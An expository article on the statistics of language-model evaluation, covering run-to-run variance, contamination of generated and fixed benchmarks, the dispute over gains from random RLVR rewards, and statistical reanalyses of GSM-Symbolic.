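Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Detecting a 5-point difference between two versions of Flamant and colleagues' generator on ZebraLogic would take 29 training runs per version. At about 55 hours per run, that is about 3,200 hours of computing. On GeneralZebra, where the spread is 0.9 points, the formula gives four runs per version even for a 2-point difference, though it somewhat underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. Researchers can therefore improve an in-distribution score step by step with a few runs per step, but with so few runs on ZebraLogic they could easily mistake noise for progress.

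The ZebraLogic spread is also uncertain, with an interval from 4.0 to 19.3 points. To detect a 5-point difference, we would need 11 runs per version if the true spread were 4.0 points, and more than 230 if it were 19.3.

Verma stresses that σ must be the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between saved versions of a model within one run or the sampling error of the test. Reducing σ sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, models stored with 4-bit numbers varied about a third as much between runs as models stored with 16-bit numbers, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about 7.

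### Thirty questions are very few

A single trained model can also get very different scores on a small benchmark from one run to the next. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the decoding seed. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, scores varied by up to 15 points.

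The researchers describe variations of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations. But if sampled answers to different problems are independent, their noise on a 30-problem test cannot have a standard deviation above √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15-point figure is more plausible as the difference between high and low scores. Either way, the variation is large compared with the progress researchers were reporting. Several small models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model improved on this benchmark by no more than the starting model's scores varied by chance.

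Changes unrelated to the model's ability can have similar effects. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters, and its AIME score varied by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten attempts per problem and using the same hardware and software for every model in a comparison.

Averaging a model's score over repeated attempts removes much of the noise from sampled answers, but it doesn't add any problems. If a model solves 30 percent of all AIME-like problems, its score on a set of 30 has a sampling error of 8.4 points. Repeating those problems does little to reduce this error if the model reliably solves some and fails the rest. In an example from Verma, a partly trained model scored 66.7 percent on about 36 trivia questions, but only 55.6 percent on a later test with 500. For scores near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 16 points with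 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

### Why a thousand puzzles can be worth a hundred

A generator can produce as many test items as anyone wants, but whether more items help depends on what the score should estimate. Each independently drawn puzzle adds information about how well a model does on that generator's puzzles, and the sampling error of 0.8 points for GeneralZebra is correct for that purpose. More puzzles help less in estimating how well the model solves logic puzzles in general, because puzzles that share a template are not independent evidence. A system that misreads "directly left of" will tend to fail every puzzle that relies on the phrase, so the hundredth such failure adds little information.

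Statisticians account for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. If ρ is 0, results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups. If ρ is 1, the model gets either all or none of a group right. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative.

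If a test has 50 puzzles from each of 20 templates and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so its 1,000 puzzles measure accuracy only as precisely as about 93 independent ones. For a score of 64.7 percent, this raises the sampling error from 1.5 to 5.0 points. Generating more puzzles from the same templates barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent puzzles cannot exceed the number of templates divided by ρ, which is 100 here. Writing new templates helps more, since 1,000 templates with one puzzle each would give 1,000 independent puzzles.

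Questions can also be grouped by conversation. The hard default-reasoning part of Sadhu and colleagues' benchmark has 9,325 questions from 150 conversations, about 62 each. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 7.1, and the questions would give about as much precision as 1,300 independent ones. Sadhu and colleagues resample whole conversations when they calculate confidence intervals for their main measure of bias, which avoids overstating its precision.

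The same argument applies to a whole generator if researchers use it to measure reasoning in general, because all its puzzles then form a single group. If ρ for that group were 0.2, even a million puzzles would give no more information than five independent reasoning problems.

Scores on GeneralZebra vary little, so another training run, tested on another thousand puzzles from the generator, would probably score about the same. This consistency does not show that the system would reason well on other problems. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models were just as consistent on MNLI, scoring within 1.2 points of each other, although some had learned to use sentence structure and others had not.

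## What kinds of contamination does fresh generation prevent?

A model cannot have memorized a puzzle that did not exist when its training ended, so fresh generation protects well against leaked test items. It protects much less against other helpful material that the training data may contain, such as the same puzzle in different words, thousands of other puzzles from the same generator, or similar puzzles from elsewhere. The table orders these kinds of contamination from most specific to most general.

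| What the training data contains | Example for a logic grid puzzle | Do new generation seeds prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact item | The published puzzle, word for word | Yes, unless there are very few possible puzzles |
| A reworded item | The same puzzle with pets instead of drinks and the clues in another order | Yes for large puzzles, but small ones recur by chance |
| The template or generator | Other puzzles from the same program | No |
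| The type of task | Logic grid puzzles from books or other programs | No |

### Verbatim copies

Researchers can test whether a model has memorized a benchmark by giving it the beginning of a question and seeing whether it supplies the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, did this with several sets of mathematics problems, including MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

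The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word when given the first 60 percent of the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, and AMC is another American school competition.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
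| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last two sets appeared after Qwen2.5-Math, and the model completed none of their problems. Given only part of each MATH-500 problem, it answered 53.6 percent correctly, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained many MATH-500 problems, probably with their solutions. A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a benchmark did not leak, because a model can learn from a problem without being able to recite it. Researchers can also look for memorized answers by changing names and numbers in known questions, as GSM-Symbolic does with GSM8K.

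### The dispute over random rewards

Wu and colleagues were trying to explain why RLVR improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when rewards were random, a result Shao, Li and colleagues had reported in 2025. Random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty rewards in RLVR (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). Llama and OLMo 2, an open model, gained little or got worse.

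Wu and colleagues considered two explanations: random rewards might help Qwen retrieve memorized answers, or Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any training helps it. If the second explanation were true, random rewards should also help on problems that Qwen had never seen. So they wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those numbers. Each expression takes one to 20 steps to evaluate. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems.

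The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would rarely earn a reward for an exact match. The team therefore used a graded reward. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 8,590 when the correct one is 8,586 loses the half for absolute error but almost none of the half for relative error, so it earns about 0.5.

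With correct rewards, Qwen's results on the held-out problems improved steadily and surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and there was at most a marginal improvement on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. When the team rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones, performance collapsed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the random-reward gains on MATH-500. The comparison with RandomCalculation supports this, but the two benchmarks differ in more than freshness. RandomCalculation tests long arithmetic instead of competition mathematics and uses a graded reward instead of a right-or-wrong one. Format also contributed to the MATH-500 gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower on MATH-500 with its official chat template than without it, and much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model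 back to its score without the template.

Shao and colleagues attribute their result to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far a round of training can change a token's probability. Random rewards push probabilities up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes would cancel out. With a typical clipping limit, the average push is upward once a token's probability has fallen by more than a fifth, and downward once it has risen by more than a fifth. A token that starts at 85 percent never gets the downward push, because rising by a fifth would take it to 102 percent. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model was already likely to produce. Shao and colleagues believed this was reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues accept the mechanism but think it strengthens memorized answers.

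In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They studied MATH-500 problems that the model had answered correctly only after training with spurious rewards, and linked many of these successes to a few of its middle layers. They then built a detector for the associated activity and weakened the relevant neurons whenever it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 such problems, and weakening the neurons undid 19 of the successes. The detector did not fire on any of the 30 AIME 2025 problems or the 100 from LiveMathBench.

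Some of the gains therefore seem to depend on a process the model uses on old benchmark questions but not on new ones. But 109 of the 128 successes remained successes after the intervention. The team also classed problems as leaked because training had turned wrong answers into right ones, which assumes part of what they wanted to show. They treated another benchmark, MinervaMath, as contaminated because its score had shifted so much, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4 percent of MinervaMath problems in Wu and colleagues' 60-percent test.

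*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. Random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers, and a strong model produces fewer wrong answers. The paper reports gains in Llama and QwQ models, for which nobody had reported contamination, and argues that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them.

In October 2026, new results on synthetic problems weakened the case that contamination is the sole cause of gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training and trained each further on synthetic arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. Random rewards added an average of 4.3 points to the score of the version saved at the end of general training. OLMo 2's developers had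 then switched to a selected mixture with more task-focused text. For a version saved soon after the switch, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5 percent, and four of eight runs reached between 59 and 77.5 percent.

The effect varied widely across 12 saved versions from this later stage. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three versions. Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later version on identical sampled answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9, so the quality of the sampled answers cannot fully explain the effect either.

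Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a math problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. Without the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Indicating the type of task seems to have been enough for the model to make better use of skills it already had.

Leaked answers cannot explain gains on synthetic problems, but practice at the same type of task might, since the large gains appeared only after OLMo 2 had begun training on task-focused text. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, consider the cause an open question because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. They agree with Wu and colleagues that on a benchmark older than the model, almost any reward can appear to help. Mao and colleagues' results also show that a gain on fresh problems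 does not always mean a model has learned to reason better, because training can also bring out what it could nearly do before.

### Reworded copies

Developers usually try to filter test items out of their training data. Most filters look for shared strings of text, so they miss *semantic duplicates*, which pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model.

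They converted about 260 gigabytes of text into lists of numbers that place passages with similar meanings close together. The text included all the data from the later stages of training and a 1 percent sample of the rest. For each test item, they took passages from the closest 0.1 percent and asked another language model whether learning to solve the passage's problem would be enough to solve the test item. They checked the model's answers against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. The model wrongly marked at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates as duplicates, but missed up to 30 percent of the pairs in which one problem contained the other.

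Every problem in MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicate pairs. The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds because the exercises are so elementary. One asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contained such a function with different variable names, as almost any large collection of Python code would.

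The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic's puzzles, and at least about 70 percent of those four by four or larger, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model, and they have since fixed the error. The score had risen from 18 to 28.4 percent in an earlier stage of training, in which Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies, and then to 32.9 percent after reinforcement learning. They attribute the last rise to the copies, although reinforcement learning on other problems could have contributed. The model could not have used memorized answers from these copies to solve new puzzles from ZebraLogic's generator.

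To measure how duplicates affect scores, the team split MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP in half and trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related control benchmark: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP.

| Benchmark and training material | Half used in training (%) | Other half (%) | Control (%) |
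|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before this training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, new stories with partly changed plots | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, before this training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased and reordered with new values | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
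| MBPP, before this training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The MuSR items are murder mysteries with two suspects. MuSR's developers generated each story from a tree of facts. Spiesberger and colleagues made duplicates by writing new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing facts that did not affect the answer. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, while the control stayed flat. The team calls this pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that a gain extends to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

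The mysteries in the unused half had no duplicates in this training data, so the model must have learned something that MuSR mysteries have in common. This could be the way the generator builds its plots, the style of the stories, or a method that worked in Claude's solutions. New mysteries from the same generator would share most of these features, so fresh generation would probably not have removed the gain.

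On ZebraLogic, by contrast, paraphrased puzzles barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the altered puzzles and their solutions had become too unlike the originals. The results are also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of ZebraLogic, including many puzzles in the "unseen" half.

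In the MBPP experiment, semantic duplicates also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, more than they raised either half of MBPP. Solving reworded exercises seems to have taught the model some Python that was useful elsewhere. The 7.2-point gain on the unused half of MBPP is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, whereas the MuSR gain is nearly six times its standard error.

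The unchanged control scores are weak evidence that nothing transferred. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing earns about 24 percent, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge asks science questions, and better logic-puzzle skills might not help with those. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend controls that come from the same field and on which the model already scores well above chance.

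They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. Based on MBPP, they estimated that about four in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, three different models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained on ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained on ordinary examples got worse. The rate is realistic for each mystery, but together the duplicates made up 5 percent of the training set, so the models trained on many stories of one kind. The Olmo 3 data that the team searched contained no MuSR duplicates.

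### How often does a generator repeat itself?

A generator can recreate a training puzzle by chance. Flamant and colleagues call such overlap "vanishingly unlikely", which is true of large puzzles but not of the smallest ones. The likelihood also depends on what counts as the same puzzle.

The best system trained on 400,000 puzzles, about 16,000 for each of 25 sizes. The table compares the number of training puzzles per size with the number of possible solution grids, which is (N!)^M for N people and M attributes. The last column assumes that all puzzles of a given size use the same names and values.

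| Size (people × attributes) | Possible grids | Expected appearances of each grid in 16,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 74 |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 0.05 |
| 5 × 5 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 0.0000006 |
| 6 × 6 | 1.4 × 10^17 | about 10^−13 |

The generator draws names and values from many categories, so word-for-word repeats are rare even among small puzzles. But changing the names does not change the logic. For example, one puzzle might have Arnold drinking tea in House 1, Peter drinking water in House 2 and Eric drinking milk in House 3. Another might have Eric drinking milk in House 1, Arnold drinking water in House 2 and Peter drinking tea in House 3. If Eric is renamed Arnold, Arnold is renamed Peter, Peter is renamed Eric, and milk and tea are exchanged, the second grid becomes the first.

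All ZebraLogic grids of the same size are identical except for the names of their values, so renaming can turn any one into any other. If a grid has M attributes with N values each, there are N! ways to rename the values of each attribute and (N!)^M ways to rename them all. Each way turns a given grid into a different one, and there are only (N!)^M grids of that size, so renaming can produce every one of them.

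GeneralZebra has more grids that renaming cannot turn into one another, because about half its attributes have an order. Exchanging "30 years old" and "40 years old", for example, would change who is older. With N people and K ordered attributes, where K is at least one, there are (N!)^(K−1) such grids. The exponent is K − 1 because the people's names are still interchangeable. Six people and three ordered attributes give 720² = 518,400 grids, so a test puzzle of this kind would have about a 3 percent chance of sharing its underlying grid with one of 16,000 training puzzles.

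Most of what is structurally new in a logic grid puzzle comes from its clues, because two puzzles with the same grid can have different clues and so require different deductions.

The patterns of clues can be counted when a puzzle has two houses. Each attribute then has only two possible orders, and most clues either settle the order of one attribute ("Arnold lives in House 1") or tie two attributes together ("The tea drinker owns the cat"). A puzzle with M attributes and no spare clues needs exactly M clues, which connect every attribute to the house numbers either directly or through other attributes. Cayley's formula gives (M+1)^(M−1) ways to make these connections.

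| Attributes | Clue patterns with two houses | Average appearances of each in 16,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5,333 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 125 | 128 |
| 5 | 1,296 | 12 |
| 6 | 16,807 | 1 |

Some clues settle two attributes at once. For example, if there are only two houses and Arnold lives to the left of the tea drinker, both positions follow. Such clues and ordered attributes add a few patterns, and a generator will not produce all patterns equally often. Even so, a training set of 16,000 puzzles with two houses and two attributes almost certainly contains many with the same logic as the next puzzle generated.

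By contrast, a grid with six houses and six attributes has well over a thousand true clues of the types that ZebraLogic uses, and there are about 10^45 ways to choose 20 of them. Even if only one choice in 10^25 made a valid puzzle without redundant clues, there would be 10^20 puzzles, and 16,000 would be a negligible share of them.

Two-person puzzles make up about a fifth of GeneralZebra, so some of its puzzles almost certainly repeat the logic of training puzzles. This probably has little effect on the 93.2 percent score, because the system still had to translate the clues correctly. On ZebraLogic's two-house puzzles, whose logic must have been just as familiar, the same system averaged between 73.0 and 94.5 percent depending on the number of attributes.

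A large number of possible problems can also make a benchmark seem safer from contamination than it is. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents 44 generated tasks, each with more than 10^15 possible problems, and cites this number as a guarantee against contamination. But adding two eight-digit numbers also gives more than 10^15 problems, and a single method solves them all. The paper cites as another guarantee that its generator can turn a problem into an equivalent one that looks different. This works against a model that has memorized the wording, but the new problem is a semantic duplicate by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition.

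### When does training on the generator count as contamination?

Training on a generator's puzzles can be legitimate practice or contamination, depending on what the researchers claim. If Flamant and colleagues claim that their system can solve new puzzles from their generator, training it on 400,000 other puzzles from that generator is legitimate, just as using practice papers is for a driving theory test.

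If the score is meant to show that the system can solve logic puzzles in general, these training puzzles give it an unfair advantage. The system learns from them the clue types, sentence templates and answer format, which a solver outside the benchmark would not know in advance. Choosing different seeds cannot remove this advantage.

A developer can also prepare a model for a fixed benchmark without using any of its items. Flamant and colleagues raised their model's ZebraLogic score from 4.1 to 64.7 percent by copying the benchmark's layout and clue types in their own generator. A search of their training data would find no leaked ZebraLogic puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues link their findings to what Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called "training on the test task" in 2024. Those three researchers argued that such training confounds evaluation. If one model has practiced a type of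 task more than another, the difference in their scores reflects that practice as well as any difference in general ability.

The problem is hard to avoid once a generator is public, as Reasoning Gym is. A later model's score on new Reasoning Gym puzzles could reflect transfer or training on the same kinds of puzzles, depending on whether its developers trained it on the library.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that this may not matter. Developers may try to include every common task in training, so that users rarely ask for anything unfamiliar. A high score on familiar kinds of problem would then show that a model can do what users need. They accept the point but reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer test on unfamiliar problems. They add that even excellent coverage of known tasks may not be equivalent, in practice, to handling new ones.

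### What safeguards can detect

Researchers who train and test on the same generator need not rely on chance alone to keep the training and test sets apart. In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used three safeguards at once for a set of 125 interactive picture puzzles, similar to the CAPTCHAs that websites use to block bots. A separate program generates each kind of puzzle.

They reserved three generation seeds for the test. They also used separate photographs, textures and 3D models for training and the test. Finally, they computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each training puzzle's spatial layout and discarded any puzzle whose hash matched one in the test. This catches puzzles that have the same layout despite coming from different seeds.

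Ding and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 55,000 worked examples from these programs, and its success rate on the test rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent. The safeguards make it unlikely that the model had memorized answers. But the same 125 programs produced both the training puzzles and the test, so the rise shows skill at those kinds of puzzles. The team used other benchmarks to test for transfer.

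Similar safeguards would work for logic grids. Separate lists of names and values would show whether a system depends on familiar words. A hash of the finished text would catch only exact copies, but researchers could first replace the values with neutral labels and put the clues in a standard order, so that puzzles that differ only in their names would have the same hash. This check would reject nearly every new puzzle at the smallest sizes because those sizes offer so little variety.

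These methods help only researchers who control the training data. To check other developers' models, the maker of a benchmark can publish the puzzles from some seeds and keep those from other seeds private. Both sets come from the same generator with the same settings, so they should be equally difficult apart from chance. If a model released later does clearly better on the public set, its training data probably included those puzzles. Publishing the puzzles themselves, not just the seeds, helps because web crawlers are more likely to copy a page than to run a generator. Testing an older model on both sets first would show whether one happens to be easier.

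| Safeguard | Contamination it can prevent or reveal | Contamination it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved generation seeds | Training on the test puzzles themselves | The same puzzle from another seed |
| Hash of the layout or clues | Repeats from different seeds, including renamed ones if the hash ignores names | Puzzles that are almost the same |
| Separate names or images | Reliance on familiar words or pictures | Familiar logic, templates and clue types |
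| Public and private puzzles | Leaks of published puzzles into other developers' models | Training on the generator, which raises both scores |

Comparing scores on public and private puzzles also requires many test items. For a model that scores about 65 percent, each set needs about 1,400 puzzles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With only 16 puzzles in each set, the difference would have to exceed 33 points to be statistically significant.

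Real leaks may produce much smaller differences. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic, it scored only five points higher on that half than on the other. A leak like this would raise the score on the whole benchmark by about 2.5 points compared with fresh puzzles. Generating more fresh puzzles has limited value for detecting such a difference, because ZebraLogic has just 1,000 puzzles. At scores near 50 percent, a difference would have to be at least about 4.4 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected, even with unlimited fresh puzzles.

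## What does a drop on regenerated versions of known questions show?

People wrote most fixed benchmarks one question at a time, so there is no private set of equally difficult questions to compare them with. Researchers can make such a set by turning each published question into a generator that keeps the wording and logic but draws new names and numbers. If a model does worse on the new versions, it may have memorized the originals. But the new versions may also be harder, the model's skill may be unreliable, or the drop may be due to chance.

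### From a question to a template

In one GSM8K question, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question asks how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned such questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. In this template, the numbers of blocks, animals and rings can each be between 5 and 100, the number of balls between 85 and 200, and the total between 100 and 500. The four numbers must add up to the total. One version has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, so the answer is 90 balls.

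The team made templates from 100 randomly chosen GSM8K test questions and used them to generate 50 test sets, each with one version of every question. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 did better on the originals than on a typical regenerated set. They also made versions with extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with an irrelevant clause. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the models.

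| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one question with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The paper reports that such clauses lowered scores by up to 65 percent. The figure is in percentage points and matches the fall in Phi-3-mini's score from 83.7 percent on the full GSM8K test to 18.0 percent on questions with these clauses.

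### The argument that the models do not reason

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason formally. Their argument has four premises:

1. All versions of a question require the same reasoning steps.
2. A system that truly understands a question will therefore solve either all its versions or none.
3. The models' scores vary between sets of versions, are lower than on the originals, and fall sharply when a clause is added that should make no difference.
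4. Matching questions to similar ones in the training data would produce these results.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else explains the results equally well. For example, a model can choose the right steps but make arithmetic mistakes because the numbers are larger.

### How much should scores vary?

The best and worst of the 50 scores were more than 12 points apart for Google's Gemma2-9b and about 15 points apart for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that scores varied at all when only names and numbers had changed.

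Chance alone could produce a wider range. If a model solves 80 percent of questions, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. If those scores are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of 50 will be about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average, or 18 points.

The observed ranges are smaller because every set contains versions of the same 100 questions, so no set gets an unusually large share of hard ones. Suppose a model always solves 70 of the questions and solves each of the other 30 a third of the time. Its scores average 80 percent with a standard deviation of only √(30 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 2.6 points, so the expected range is about 12 points.

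Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made a similar argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). In a reply added to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues object to treating each answer as a weighted coin toss. They give the example of a student who knows only grade-school mathematics and so scores exactly 50% on every test made up of half grade-school and half high-school questions. They also show that Gemma2-9b failed some questions it had originally solved after only the names were changed, so larger numbers cannot explain those failures.

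In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran the benchmark and found that Phi-3.5-mini solved all versions or none for only 33 of the 100 questions, counting the original as a version. On the other 67, its success depended on the names and numbers. But a model that reasons correctly and sometimes slips would also produce mixed results, so we cannot tell from the range of scores which kind of failure occurred.

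### Is the average really lower?

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0 percent on the originals and averaged 82.1 percent on the regenerated sets, whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If the originals were just another regenerated set, a score at least this far from the average in either direction would occur about 8 percent of the time.

The same difference looks overwhelming in the test Mirzadeh and colleagues used, which compares the originals' score with the average of the 50 sets. That average has a standard error of 0.5 points. The test treats the originals' score as exact, although that score comes from only 100 questions, each in a single version. In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but maintain that extensive statistical testing would add little to their paper's main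 argument.

Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found significant differences for four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the new versions of the questions, and Llama3-8B did better. However, the results for Llama3-8B and Gemma-7b probably come from an error in the original paper. Both belong to pairs, five in all, in which the paper's results table gives a base model and its instruction-trained version exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions, as if one model's results had been entered twice. In the paper, Llama3-8B rises from 61.0 to 74.6 percent and Gemma-7b falls from 50.0 to 25.6. In Długosz and colleagues' rerun, Llama3-8B falls from 55.0 to 47.4, and Gemma-7b barely changes, from 48.0 to 47.7.

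### Comparing each question with its own versions

A more sensitive test compares each original with its own versions, because some questions are much harder than others. Długosz and colleagues used a *mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates how easy each question is for a language model and how much regeneration changes its chance of success. The equation is

ln(p/(1−p)) = a + u_q + b × V

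Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a new version. The term u_q is higher for easy questions and lower for hard ones, and it is the same for every version of question q. This term is called a *random effect* because the method treats its 100 values as draws from one normal distribution and estimates the width of that distribution. The coefficient b is the average effect of regeneration on the log-odds. For Microsoft's Phi-2, regeneration multiplies the odds of a correct answer by an estimated 0.23. If Phi-2 had a 50 percent chance on an original, it would have about a 19 percent chance on a new version.

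The team measured the uncertainty by repeating the analysis on 2,000 resamples of the 100 questions, keeping each question together with its versions because they are not independent.

The analysis covered 20 open models and left out OpenAI's. Eight showed a significant drop at the 5 percent level. After a correction for running 20 tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent, remained significant.

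The other drops may not be zero. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the median change was a drop of about 6 points, which is too small to detect reliably in a single model with only 100 original questions. But the 19 drops are not independent evidence of memorization, because every model answered the same questions. If the new versions are slightly harder, nearly all the models should do slightly worse.

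### Larger numbers and different prompts

The new versions contain larger numbers. The toy template cannot reproduce its original question because its ranges exclude the original total of 62 and answer of 14. Długosz and colleagues found a significant shift toward larger numbers across the whole benchmark. Mirzadeh and colleagues had noticed a slight increase but considered it too small to matter, partly because Gemma2-9b-it's written calculations were 98.9 percent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the new versions.

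To correct for number size, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. The original toy question scores 5.1 and the version with 238 toys scores 7.4. They estimate that each extra point multiplies Phi-3.5-mini's odds of success by 0.74, so this 2.3-point difference would cut the odds roughly in half.

After controlling for number size, the effect of regeneration remained significant for four of the eight models (Phi-2, Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B and Llama-3-8B). It lost significance for the other four, but number size explains some of those drops better than others. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correction moved the odds ratio from 0.33 to 0.59, much closer to 1, which would mean no effect. For Gemma-2b, it moved the odds ratio only from 0.42 to 0.49, so number size explains little of that drop, even though the effect is no longer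 significant.

The team also changed the eight worked examples that come before each question. Two alternative sets reworded the examples or divided them into sections, and two had the model write Python code, which a computer then ran. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer statistically significant under any of the four alternatives. Phi-2's drop persisted with both text formats but disappeared with both code formats. With the simpler code format, Phi-2 solved 63.0 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the new versions. This suggests that arithmetic errors caused most of its 20-point drop.

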